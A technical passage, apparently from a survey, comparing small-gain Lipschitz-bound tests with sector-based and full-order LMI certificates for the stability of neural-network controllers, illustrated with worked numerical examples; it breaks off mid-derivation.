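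Even these formulations can overestimate the Lipschitz constant when a neuron is exactly at its kink. At x = 1, both neurons of relu(x − 1) − relu(1 − x) have input 0, and a program that allows either slope for each can turn both on and return 2 instead of 1. For relu(x) − relu(x), the program can turn on only the first neuron at x = 0 and return 1 instead of 0. Sbihi and colleagues show that the problem affects only a set of networks with measure zero, so random weights almost never produce it. Engineers can still run into it when they build a network by hand or copy neurons within one.

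If a separate proof shows that the state stays in a known region, the bound only has to hold there. Knowing the range of each neuron's input narrows the range of its slope. A tanh neuron whose input stays between 2 and 3 has slopes between 0.01 and 0.07, not between 0 and 1. LipSDP can use this information by replacing the neuron inequality with

(δw − αδv)(βδv − δw) ≥ 0

for slopes between α and β. For x between 1 and 2, both neurons of relu(x) − relu(x) have slope exactly 1, so δw₁ = δw₂ and the bound falls to 0, the true value. For x between −1 and 1, either neuron can be on or off, and the bound stays at 1.

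*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adds such slope intervals to the layer-by-layer method and proves that narrowing them never makes the best available bound worse.

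## How sector-based Lyapunov certificates differ from gain-based ones

A gain-based certificate reduces the network to a single gain bound before testing stability. The main alternative, a sector-based certificate, includes every neuron in the stability LMI and searches for a Lyapunov function directly. It can certify loops that no single gain bound can, but the LMI grows with the network, and the resulting guarantee usually applies to one equilibrium rather than to all pairs of trajectories.

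### One sector and one multiplier for each neuron

In the version by Yin and colleagues, the first step is to separate the network's activation functions from everything linear. Stack the inputs of all the neurons into a vector v and their outputs into a vector w. For one hidden layer,

v = W₁x + b₁,  w = φ(v),  u = W₂w + b₂.

Deeper networks have the same form, except that v also depends linearly on w. The plant and the weights together make one linear system in feedback with the scalar functions wᵢ = φ(vᵢ). Control engineers call this a Lurie system and were studying it long before neural controllers existed.

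The second step is to find an equilibrium x̄ and run it through the network, which gives the equilibrium values v̄ᵢ and w̄ᵢ for every neuron. Write Δ for the distance of a quantity from its equilibrium value, so Δx = x − x̄. (The symbol δ still means the difference between two arbitrary runs.) A sector [αᵢ, βᵢ] centred on the equilibrium gives the quadratic constraint

(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

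The third step is to give each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and look for a positive definite P, with V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx, such that

V(AΔx + BΔu) − V(Δx) + Σ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

for all Δx and Δw that are not both zero. The values the network really produces make the sum nonnegative, so V must fall at every step. Since Δu and Δv are linear in Δx and Δw, the condition is an LMI in P and the multipliers. It has one row for each state and each neuron. For a pendulum with two states and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, that is 66 rows and 64 multipliers.

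Apart from the intervals introduced below, this is the Circle Criterion for several nonlinearities. Richardson, Turner and Gunn, in *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems*, warn that this criterion takes little computation but becomes very conservative when there are many nonlinearities, as there are in a neural network.

### Local sectors and the region of attraction

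With the global sector [0, 1] for every neuron, the LMI has the same limitation as the small-gain test: the plant must be stable without the network. This is because the sector allows every Δwᵢ to be zero, in which case the LMI requires V(AΔx) < V(Δx).

Narrower sectors remove this limitation. Between −r and r, tanh lies between the lines through the origin with slopes tanh(r)/r and 1. The lower slope is 0.76 for r = 1 and 0.997 for r = 0.1, so tanh is almost a known linear function near the origin.

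To find such sectors, Yin and colleagues choose an interval around v̄ᵢ for the input of each neuron in the first layer, then compute intervals for the later layers. Each neuron's input interval determines its output interval. The half-width of a neuron's input interval in the next layer is the sum of these output half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of the connecting weight. The calculation takes almost no time, but it treats the neurons as if they varied independently. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, it gives the range ±1.52 for tanh(x) − tanh(x), even though this difference is always zero.

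The sectors are valid only while the first layer's inputs stay in their intervals, so the proof also has to keep the state from leaving. Let rᵢ be the half-width for neuron i and W₁ᵢ the corresponding row of W₁. The extra condition is

W₁ᵢ P⁻¹ W₁ᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ²  for every neuron i in the first layer.

The left side is the largest value of (Δvᵢ)² on the ellipsoid V(Δx) ≤ 1. If the state is in this ellipsoid, the sector bounds hold, so V decreases and the next state is also in the ellipsoid. By induction, the bounds hold at every later step, so the whole ellipsoid lies in the region of attraction.

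The loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)) fails the global small-gain test under any re-centring, but it passes this one. For r = 4, the lower slope is 0.25, and P = 1/16 and λ = 1/8 satisfy both conditions, which certifies every initial state from −4 to 4. Larger intervals work until the lower slope falls to 0.2, just below r = 5, which is also where the true region of attraction ends. The method is exact here because there is one state and one neuron.

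Yin and colleagues point out that widening the intervals leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the sectors. They suggest using one half-width for the whole first layer, trying a grid of values and keeping the largest ellipsoid. For each value, the semidefinite program minimises the trace of P to find a large ellipsoid.

ReLU networks benefit less from small intervals. On any interval around its kink, however short, ReLU has both slopes 0 and 1, so the sector stays [0, 1]. If all biases are zero, every neuron has its kink at the origin, and the certificate fails for any unstable plant, whatever intervals are chosen. Biases help by moving the kinks away from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, a neuron acts as the identity if its input there is clearly positive and outputs zero if its input there is clearly negative.

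Yin and colleagues' main example is an inverted pendulum with the 64-neuron tanh controller described above, trained by reinforcement learning. They held the biases at zero during training so that the upright position would be an equilibrium. The pendulum is nonlinear because gravity acts through the sine of the angle θ. They write sin θ as θ minus the remainder θ − sin θ, and treat the remainder and the motor's torque limit as additional nonlinearities. The remainder lies in the sector [0, 0.087] for angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees). With a half-width of 0.1 for the first layer, the program finds an ellipsoid of angles and angular velocities from which the pendulum settles upright.

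### Comparing with one point or with any point

A sector bound compares each neuron with its value at the equilibrium, while a slope bound compares any two of its values. If the sectors are all [0, 1] and the activation function has slopes in [0, 1], both bounds give the same LMI. The constraints Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0, for deviations from the equilibrium, and δwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≥ 0, for differences between two trajectories, have the same coefficients, and the LMI contains neither the equilibrium nor the biases. A solution therefore proves that any two trajectories converge to each other, even if it was computed only to show convergence to the equilibrium.

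The two kinds of bound differ when the neuron's input is confined to an interval. The table gives the lower limits for tanh between −r and r.

| r | Lower limit of the sector | Lower limit of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

In the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)), each step multiplies a small gap between two trajectories by about 1.2 minus the slope of tanh at x(k). The gap shrinks only where that slope exceeds 0.2, which is for x between −1.44 and 1.44. Slope bounds therefore certify contraction only on this interval, while sector bounds certify convergence to the origin from almost any starting point between −5 and 5.

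This difference reflects how the loop behaves. Two runs that start at 4.90 and 4.95 both converge to zero, so the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero too. But it first grows from 0.05 to a peak of about 2.1 after 22 steps. The sector certificate is correct for this loop, yet it does not show that a small disturbance can have a large temporary effect.

An equilibrium proof can also use more kinds of constraint than an incremental proof. Grönqvist and Rantzer (2022), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks*, list the constraints available in three settings. The absolute setting compares signals with zero, the relative setting compares them with a known constant reference, such as an equilibrium, and the incremental setting compares two arbitrary runs. For the incremental setting, they list only the slope bound on each individual neuron.

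Constraints that link two neurons can't be used here because they hold within a single run but not for the difference between two runs, which is also why LipSDP-Network was invalid. Biases cause a milder form of this problem in the relative setting, since they give each neuron its own reference value. For ReLU, Grönqvist and Rantzer avoid the problem by dividing each neuron's input and output by the size of its reference value. All neurons with a positive reference then follow one common curve, and all those with a negative reference follow another, so constraints that link neurons are valid again within each group. This rescaling doesn't work for tanh.

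To show the cost of having fewer constraints, they use the network

π(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x),

which equals x. In the absolute setting their program finds the correct gain of 1. It uses the facts that a ReLU's output is never negative, is never less than its input, and always equals one of the two, 0 or the input. In the incremental setting, the program finds 2, just as LipSDP does for the shifted network relu(x − 1) − relu(1 − x). If ten copies are connected in series, the true gain is still 1 but the incremental bound is 1,024.

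Richardson and colleagues build the same ReLU facts into stability LMIs for an equilibrium at the origin, as do Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*. Richardson and colleagues tested eight examples with at most five neurons, and the ReLU version of the Circle Criterion increased the largest gain they could certify by up to a factor of two.

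Slope bounds can also improve an equilibrium proof without making it incremental. Yin and colleagues add a constraint that compares each neuron's values at consecutive steps of the same run. This can enlarge the certified region, but it adds one state per neuron to the Lyapunov function. With two plant states and 64 neurons, the number of independent entries in P would rise from 3 to 2,211.

### Incremental constraints on part of the state space

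Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, compute an interval for each neuron's input over a box of states. For a smooth activation function, the smallest and largest derivatives on that interval give a narrower slope range, which replaces [0, 1] in the neuron's constraint.

ReLU neurons that are on throughout the box satisfy δw = δv, those that are off throughout it satisfy δw = 0, and the rest keep the slope range [0, 1]. The first two constraints are equations, so their multipliers may have either sign, which gives the solver more freedom.

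The engineer then chooses a quadratic inequality in the input change δx and the output change δπ, and an LMI tests whether every pair of points in the box satisfies it. Choosing L²‖δx‖² − ‖δπ‖² ≥ 0 gives a local Lipschitz bound. For a handwritten-digit classifier, this lowered the bound from 14.4 to 6.8 when each pixel could change by up to 0.059. Requiring instead that V not grow gives a stability test.

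Hashemi and colleagues apply the stability test to a two-state plant whose eigenvalues are both 1.2. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained on 6,284 samples to imitate model predictive control. The largest box for which they find a P extends 0.669 from the origin in each direction, whereas the original controller's constraints allow each state to reach 5. Inside the box they fit the largest ellipsoid of the form V(x) ≤ c. The test has to succeed even if all the undecided neurons stay at their equilibrium values. Since the plant is unstable, the neurons that are on throughout the box must therefore stabilise it, or at least stop it from diverging, as a linear controller would.

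Hashemi and colleagues use the certificate only to show that the state never leaves the ellipsoid. But the LMI covers every pair of points in the box, so it also shows that the gap between any two trajectories starting in the ellipsoid never grows, as measured by V. Proving that the gap shrinks requires a stronger inequality, in which V falls by a fixed factor at each step. Hashemi and colleagues state this condition too, but test only the weaker one in this example.

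### How the two proofs are related

The incremental version of the neuron-by-neuron LMI, which is the full-order test, contains the small-gain test as a special case. For one hidden layer, the full-order test asks for a positive definite P and a diagonal matrix T of nonnegative multipliers such that

V(Aδx + BW₂δw) − V(δx) + 2δwᵀT(W₁δx − δw) < 0

for all δx and δw that are not both zero. The first two terms involve the plant and the last one the neurons.

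A lemma by Wang and colleagues separates them. It introduces a quadratic function of the state gap and the control gap,

s(δx, δu) = δxᵀY₁δx + 2δxᵀY₃δu + δuᵀY₂δu,

whose three matrices are additional unknowns. The full-order test then splits into a plant half and a network half:

V(Aδx + Bδu) − V(δx) < s(δx, δu),

s(δx, W₂δw) + 2δwᵀT(W₁δx − δw) < 0.

The two halves together are equivalent to the full-order inequality. If both hold, setting δu = W₂δw and adding them cancels s and gives the full-order inequality. Conversely, if the full-order inequality holds, let s be the left side of the plant half plus ε(‖δx‖² + ‖δu‖²), for some small ε > 0. The plant half then holds, and the network half becomes the full-order inequality with a small extra term, which a strict inequality can absorb.

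Setting Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L² and Y₃ = 0 gives s = ‖δu‖²/L² − ‖δx‖². The plant half then becomes the small-gain LMI, and the network half, multiplied by L², becomes the LipSDP condition for the bound L. Other choices of s give the variants of the small-gain test. If π(x) = Kx + r(x) and L is a Lipschitz bound for the remainder r, then s = ‖δu − Kδx‖²/L² − ‖δx‖² gives the re-centred test. Changing units replaces the identity matrices in Y₁ and Y₂ with other positive definite matrices.

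Whenever the small-gain test succeeds with a LipSDP bound, the full-order test succeeds too, with the same P. The same is true for the ECLipsE bounds and the product of layer norms, because they also come from multipliers that satisfy LipSDP's conditions. The full-order test may still succeed when the small-gain test fails with all of these bounds.

The cross term Y₃ is one reason a sector-based test can pass when the small-gain test fails. Consider the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) with u = −0.9tanh(x). The small-gain sum is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so that test fails. The full-order test passes with P = 1 and T = 0.45, and Y₁ = −0.7, Y₂ = 1.05 and Y₃ = 0.5 satisfy both halves. Without Y₃, s has the same value for δu and −δu, so a proof would also have to cover u = +0.9tanh(x), which makes the loop unstable.

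The order can reverse when L comes from a method that doesn't treat the neurons' slopes as independent. Give the same plant the controller

u = 0.3(relu(x) − relu(−x)),

which equals 0.3x. An exact method finds L = 0.3, and the small-gain test passes because 0.5 + 0.3 < 1. The full-order test allows both neurons to have slope 1, which would make u = 0.6x and the loop x(k+1) = 1.1x(k), so it fails. LipSDP gives L = 0.6, and with that bound the small-gain test fails as well.

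The lemma also limits what re-centring can do. The full-order test with slopes in [0, 1] includes the case where every neuron is off, so it can't certify an unstable plant. A re-centred small-gain test that bounds the remainder by LipSDP can't either, because any certificate it produced would imply a full-order proof. To certify an unstable plant, an engineer needs a separate linear term in the controller, slope bounds that exclude zero, or a method that uses more than the slope range of each neuron.

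### What each method costs

The controller in Wang and colleagues' docking study has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and two output neurons. The full-order LMI has 522 rows and the small-gain LMI has 10. In their experiments on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the solver handled 60 layers of 50 neurons but ran out of memory at 80 layers. Small gain saves little computation on a single controller if L comes from LipSDP, because LipSDP's own matrix is almost as large as the full-order one. But LipSDP doesn't involve the plant, so the same L can be used with any plant, and bounds that take less computation can replace it.

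When a network is retrained, the small-gain test requires only a new Lipschitz bound. A neuron-by-neuron certificate applies to one set of weights, so the engineer has to solve the LMI again whenever they change. Grönqvist and Rantzer did this after every gradient step of a training run. Their loop contains a double integrator (a frictionless mass pushed by a force), a standard linear controller, and a small network that filters the measurement. The stability test succeeded at every step after the 884th.

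If the network has biases, the sector method also requires recomputing the equilibrium whenever the weights change. The first theorem of Yin and colleagues allows the equilibrium to lie anywhere. Their second theorem, which covers uncertain or nonlinear plants like the pendulum, assumes that it is at the origin.

| | Small gain with a Lipschitz bound | Lyapunov function with local sectors | Full-order incremental LMI |
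|---|---|---|---|
| Claim proved | Any two trajectories converge | Trajectories converge to a known equilibrium | Any two trajectories converge |
| Where it holds | Everywhere, if L is a global bound | In an ellipsoid around the equilibrium | Everywhere, or in an invariant region if the slope bounds are local |
| Biases | No effect if L comes from the weights alone | Determine the equilibrium and the sectors | No effect globally; determine local slope bounds |
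| Information about the network | One number, L | All weights, and an input interval for each neuron | All weights; input intervals for a local proof |
| Rows in the basic LMI | States + control inputs | States + neurons | States + neurons |
| After retraining | Recompute L and compare it with the known limit | Find the equilibrium and sectors again, then solve the LMI again | Solve the LMI again |

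## Why a loose Lipschitz bound makes the guarantee conservative

The small-gain test can reject a stable loop for two reasons. First, the bound L may be larger than the network's Lipschitz constant. Second, even if L is exact, the test covers every function with that constant, and some of those functions would destabilise the plant. A better algorithm can tighten L, but the test still doesn't use other information about the controller, such as whether it pushes the state towards the equilibrium or away from it.

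### A linear controller made of two neurons

Both losses appear in the loop

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − π(x(k)),  π(x) = c·relu(x) − c·relu(−x),

with c > 0. Only the first neuron is on when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. In both cases the output is cx, so the network's Lipschitz constant is c and the loop is x(k+1) = (0.5 − c)x(k). It is stable for every c below 1.5.

The norm product and LipSDP both give L = 2c, since neither rules out that both neurons are on at once.

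For c = 0.4, the test rejects the controller only because the bound overestimates its Lipschitz constant. The bound of 0.8 fails because 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, but the true constant passes with 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

For c = 0.7, the test fails even with the true Lipschitz constant, because 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 exceeds 1. Yet the loop x(k+1) = −0.2x(k) shrinks the state to a fifth of its size at every step. The test fails because a controller with the opposite sign has the same Lipschitz constant and would turn the loop into x(k+1) = 1.2x(k).

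The full-order LMI keeps the sign, and it certifies this loop with P = 1 and both multipliers equal to 0.7. Writing s = δw₁ − δw₂, its left side is

(0.5δx − 0.7s)² − δx² + 1.4sδx − 1.4(δw₁² + δw₂²),

which simplifies to

−0.75δx² + 0.7sδx − 0.21s² − 0.7(δw₁ + δw₂)².

This is negative unless all the changes are zero, because 0.7² = 0.49 is less than 4 × 0.75 × 0.21 = 0.63. Re-centring also works. If the two slopes are independent, the slope of π lies between 0 and 1.4, so moving the midpoint 0.7 into the plant leaves a remainder with bound 0.7. The test then passes with 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

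Reversing the feedback sign reverses the ranking of the tests. For c = 0.4, the exact constant certifies the resulting loop, x(k+1) = 0.9x(k), but the full-order LMI fails, as it did earlier for c = 0.3. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*. A sector or slope constraint admits several outputs for one input, and the Lyapunov function must decrease for all of them.

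Analysing the closed loop directly avoids both losses in this example. The contraction condition of Drgoňa and colleagues applies to the map from one state to the next, separately in each region where a ReLU network is affine. This example has two regions, x < 0 and x > 0, and in both the map multiplies gaps between states by |0.5 − c|. Every c below 1.5 therefore satisfies the condition. With many neurons, however, the number of regions can become very large. The condition also measures gaps in the Euclidean norm, in which many stable plants do not contract at every step.

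Sampling can show whether a tighter Lipschitz bound is worth computing. If the steepest sampled slope times the plant's gain γ is 1 or more, no valid bound L can satisfy the small-gain condition γL < 1. For this plant, the limit on the slope is 0.5. When c = 0.7, two inputs are enough to find a slope of 0.7, so the engineer needs a different test. When c = 0.4, the sampled slope is below the limit, so a tighter bound may help.

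### What the loss costs in controller gain

If a method overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor κ, the network's true constant must stay below 1/(κγ) instead of 1/γ. A designer who uses LipSDP for the two-neuron controller therefore has to halve its gain. The next table gives the limit on c for this controller with the original feedback sign. It includes a slower plant, x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − π(x(k)), for comparison.

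| Test | Limit on c, plant 0.5 | Limit on c, plant 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain with L = 2c | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Small gain with the exact constant | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Full-order LMI, or re-centring with a LipSDP bound | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Contraction in each affine region | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| True stability limit | 1.5 | 1.9 |

For the slower plant, losing information about the controller matters far more than overestimating its Lipschitz constant. An exact constant raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.1, but the full-order LMI raises it to 0.95. Slow plants have a high gain because a constant input keeps adding to the state for a long time. The small-gain guarantee must hold even if the controller reinforces this build-up.

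These limits affect how quickly the loop can settle. Without control, the slower plant takes 44 steps to reduce a deviation to 1 per cent of its initial size. It takes 29 steps with c just under 0.05, 21 with c just under 0.1, and 4 with c = 0.6, for which the full-order LMI is feasible.

A loose Lipschitz bound also weakens the performance guarantee for loops that pass the test. Suppose c = 0.2 in the plant with coefficient 0.5, and a disturbance enters together with the control input. The loop's true gain from disturbance to state is 1.43. The small-gain formula γ/(1 − γL) gives 3.33 with the exact Lipschitz constant, L = 0.2, and 10 with the loose bound, L = 0.4. A safety margin based on the gain of 10 would be seven times too large.

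### Channels, directions and units

A controller with several inputs and outputs loses more than the sign, because one number can't record which output responds to which measurement. Jin and Lavaei illustrate this with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = (tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁, sin(x₂)),

where a is unknown but lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, because of the sine. But the first output depends only on x₁, with slopes between −0.1 and 0.6, and the second depends only on x₂, with slopes between −1 and 1.

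If this function is connected to the plants x₁(k+1) = 0.3x₁(k) + u₁(k) and x₂(k+1) = 0.2x₂(k) + 0.5u₂(k), the combined plant has gain 1.43. With L = 1, the small-gain test fails because the product of the gains exceeds 1. Both loops pass when tested separately, with products of 1.43 × 0.6 = 0.86 for the first and 0.625 × 1 = 0.625 for the second.

Jin and Lavaei's certificate keeps this structure by giving every input-output pair its own slope interval and its own multiplier. They expect such structure in practice because physical limits differ between outputs and a decentralised controller receives only local measurements. But separate intervals can be looser than a Lipschitz bound. If a controller has four inputs and each partial derivative lies between −1 and 1, the intervals allow a gradient of length 2, even if the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

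Direction matters even with a single control input. The two-state plant from earlier,

x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + 2x₂(k),  x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k) + u(k),

has gain 8.25, so the test requires L to be below 0.121. That limit guards against controllers that respond to x₁, where the plant builds up most strongly. A controller that reads only x₂ stabilises the plant whenever its Lipschitz constant is below 0.5, about four times the limit.

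Badly scaled states cause the same problem. Suppose a spacecraft controller changes its thrust by 0.01 newtons per metre of position error and by 10 newtons per metre per second of velocity error. The velocity term makes its Lipschitz constant almost exactly 10. Some controllers with the same constant respond to position error with 10 newtons per metre, a thousand times more strongly than the real one.

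Changing the units removes much of this loss. In the two-state plant, measuring x₁ in a unit ten times as large reduces the plant's gain from 8.25 to 2.15. This raises the limit on the controller's Lipschitz constant from 0.121 to 0.46, and the controller that reads only x₂ keeps the same constant. Wang and colleagues' algorithm revises the scaling itself, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it.

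### Depth

Overestimation can multiply from layer to layer. For the ten copies of relu(x) − relu(−x) in series, the bound was 1,024 times too large. If the input passes through these copies before being multiplied by c, the small-gain limit on c for the plant with coefficient 0.5 falls to about 0.0005.

Trained networks don't consist of cancelling pairs, so their bounds need not grow this fast. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) proposes polynomial programs that give progressively tighter upper bounds. But Syed and Hu point out that methods based on LipSDP still scale far worse than the norm product, so engineers are more likely to fall back on a looser method as networks get deeper.

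*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) proves bounds for ReLU networks with random weights. For one hidden layer, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor, but for deeper networks the gap between them grows exponentially with depth. This gap reflects what mathematicians have yet to prove about random networks, and it doesn't show that LipSDP's bound for a particular network is loose by the same factor.

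Some of the bound's growth with depth reflects growth in the Lipschitz constant itself. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports an experiment with five fully connected networks of different depths, trained on a small one-dimensional version of the handwritten-digit data. Beyond two layers, the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant both rose with each added layer, roughly as a power law. The rising lower bound means that the trained functions became steeper, so a tighter upper bound cannot remove that part of the growth. The lower bound did not rise in this way before training, so experiments on random weights may not predict how a trained controller behaves.

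The final certificate does not always get worse with depth. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the gap between small-gain and full-order results did not widen steadily from 20 to 60 layers.

### Saturation, and states the loop never visits

A global Lipschitz bound has to cover the steepest part of the network, even if the state never goes there. Consider x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + π(x(k)) with

π(x) = 0.3x + 5relu(x − 10) − 5relu(x − 10.1).

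The controller's slope is 0.3 everywhere except between 10 and 10.1, where it is 5.3. Every trajectory converges to zero, but the global Lipschitz constant of 5.3 fails the test by a wide margin. Convergence is easy to prove locally. As long as |x| ≤ 10, each step multiplies the state by 0.8, so a trajectory that starts in this interval stays there, and the bound of 0.3 remains valid.

Disturbances could push the state out of the interval, so a local proof must account for their size. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) does this with a small-gain argument about peak values instead of energies. Peak values suit disturbances that never stop, because their total energy is infinite. The paper computes a Lipschitz constant on a region, uses it to bound the controller's peak input, and checks that this bound lies inside the region. In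 the example, if the disturbance has magnitude at most 2, the state stays within 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10, so the local bound remains valid at every step.

Saturated neurons can make the difference between local and global bounds large. The controller

π(x) = 5tanh(x + 3) − 5tanh(3)

has Lipschitz constant 5, but for x between −1 and 1 its slope is at most 0.35, because the neuron is on the flat part of its curve. With the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k), a local test certifies this interval with 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. The global test is right to fail here, since the loop has another equilibrium near −20. Whether its result is useful depends on whether the system can ever get that far from the origin.

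A Lipschitz bound also doesn't include the output limit of a saturated controller. If |u| never exceeds 10, the state of this plant eventually comes arbitrarily close to the interval from −20 to 20, however steep the controller is. This doesn't prove convergence, but it can supply the bounded region a local proof needs.

### A mixed-integer test on the same networks

In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) compared a test based on a Lipschitz constant with one that represents the network exactly. Their plant was a double integrator with position and velocity limited to ±10 and control input limited to ±1. They trained ReLU networks of various sizes on 1,000 samples of a stable model predictive controller.

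Fabiani and Goulart's Lipschitz-based test uses the difference between the network and the original predictive controller. This resembles re-centring, with the predictive controller in place of a matrix K. If the largest difference is below 0.1673, the state reaches a neighbourhood of the origin. The test proves exponential convergence to the origin itself only if the largest difference is below 0.0010 and the difference has a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436 near the origin.

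Large enough networks met the limit of 0.1673, but none met 0.0010. The Lipschitz constant of the difference was generally orders of magnitude above 0.0436. Fitting the original controller closely doesn't solve this, because a small error can still have a steep slope. For example, an error of 0.001·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001 but has slope 1 at the origin.

Schwan and colleagues' own test uses the predictive controller's optimal cost as a Lyapunov function. A mixed-integer quadratic program searches the permitted states for the one where this cost falls least under the network's control. If the cost falls by at least a small multiple of ‖x‖² even there, the loop converges from some region around the origin. The program evaluates the network's actual output at each state, so it accounts for the sign and direction of the response.

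This test proved asymptotic stability for many of the networks, including some so small that the Lipschitz-based test couldn't even show convergence to a neighbourhood. It failed for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which Schwan and colleagues attribute to chance in training. Since mixed-integer programming can also compute the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network exactly, tighter bounds alone would probably not have let the Lipschitz-based test match these results.

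A second experiment, on a power converter with two states, shows that a large L can also shrink the region a proof covers. Schwan and colleagues wanted a ball of initial states from which the network's first control input is feasible for the predictive controller. They described the feasible pairs of state and input by linear inequalities Dᵢx + Eᵢu ≤ dᵢ. Measured from the equilibrium, the input satisfies ‖u‖ ≤ L‖x‖, so every pair is feasible if the radius is at most

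min over i of dᵢ/(‖Dᵢ‖ + L‖Eᵢ‖).

When the term containing the Lipschitz bound L dominates, doubling L halves the radius. The resulting stability region was very conservative, which was attributed to the Lipschitz bound.

For the same converter, they also avoided the need for a Lipschitz constant. They designed a predictive controller that tolerates input errors of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. The largest error was 0.073, which is within that tolerance and so proves that the state reaches a small region around the equilibrium. Inside that region, an error that doesn't shrink with the state could prevent convergence, so under their theorem the loop switches to a linear controller.

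The drawback is that computing time grew exponentially with the number of layers and neurons per layer. The method also needs a predictive controller to compare with.

### Why some conservatism always remains

An exact description of the network can't remove all conservatism, because Korda showed that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers. This holds even for controllers with one hidden layer and two neurons per state.

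Korda's method represents ReLU neurons exactly and searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions of increasing degree, but the search might fail at every degree for some stable loops.

More limited questions can be easier. Korda proves that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on any bounded region if the loop is exponentially stable and meets a further technical condition. But finding a proof or a counterexample may still take too long in practice. Detailleur and colleagues cite results showing that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard, even when the network has a single neuron.

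The small-gain test rejects the two-neuron loop even though its stability can be checked with one line of algebra, so undecidability doesn't explain the rejection. The loop also shows why a failed test is not evidence of instability. With the original feedback sign, the test fails at both c = 0.7 and c = 1.6, but the loop settles within a few steps at c = 0.7 and diverges at c = 1.6, where it follows x(k+1) = −1.1x(k).

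## Tests that keep more information than a single gain

The small-gain test ignores the sign of the controller's response and which output responds to which measurement. The full-order test uses both, but its LMI grows with every neuron. Two methods fall between these tests. Jin and Lavaei bound each partial derivative of the policy separately, so their certificate covers every policy within the bounds. Wang and colleagues analyse one particular network, but choose the multipliers for its early layers before including the plant in the calculation.

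### An interval for every partial derivative

Jin and Lavaei assume that the partial derivative of output i with respect to state j always lies in a known interval [aᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ]. For example, [0, 0] means that output i does not depend on state j, and [−0.1, 1] means that it responds mostly in one direction.

To turn these intervals into a quadratic constraint, move from one state y to another state x by changing one coordinate at a time. With two states, the path is

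(y₁, y₂) → (x₁, y₂) → (x₁, x₂).

On the first leg only the first coordinate changes, so output i changes by δx₁ times the average of its first partial derivative along the leg. Call this change qᵢ₁. An average of values from an interval stays in the interval, so qᵢ₁ lies between aᵢ₁δx₁ and bᵢ₁δx₁. The second leg gives qᵢ₂ in the same way, and the total change in output i is qᵢ₁ + qᵢ₂. Every pair of output and state therefore satisfies

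(qᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼδxⱼ)(bᵢⱼδxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

This inequality has the same form as the one for a neuron with slopes between aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ, but it applies to a pair of output and state. Each pair has its own multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, so the number of multipliers does not depend on the size of the network.

For Jin and Lavaei's earlier example,

f(x₁, x₂) = (tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁, sin(x₂)) with |a| ≤ 0.1,

whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the two nonzero slope intervals, [−0.1, 0.6] and [−1, 1], give the constraints

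(q₁₁ + 0.1δx₁)(0.6δx₁ − q₁₁) ≥ 0 and (q₂₂ + δx₂)(δx₂ − q₂₂) ≥ 0.

A Lipschitz bound of 1 would also allow the first output to change by −δx₁, or by δx₂. The new constraints exclude both.

The stability proof follows the usual pattern. The plant is ẋ = Ax + B(π(x) + e), where e is the random exploration that a reinforcement learning algorithm adds to the control input, and π(0) = 0. A solver looks for a function V(x) = xᵀPx, multipliers and a number g such that

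V̇ + Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼxⱼ)(bᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) < g‖e‖² − ‖x‖²/g

whenever x, q and e are not all zero. The sum is nonnegative for any policy within the intervals. Integrating over time from a state of rest then gives ∫‖x‖² ≤ g²∫‖e‖², so the gain from e to x is at most g. For a fixed g the condition is an LMI, so Jin and Lavaei start with a small g and raise it until the solver succeeds. With 15 states and 4 outputs, the LMI for a linear plant has at most 79 rows.

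A scalar example shows what the sign of the response is worth. The plant ẋ = −x + u has gain 1, so the small-gain test requires L < 1. Suppose that all slopes of the policy lie between −5 and 0.5, so its Lipschitz constant may be as large as 5. With P = 2.25, λ = 1 and no exploration, the left side of the condition is

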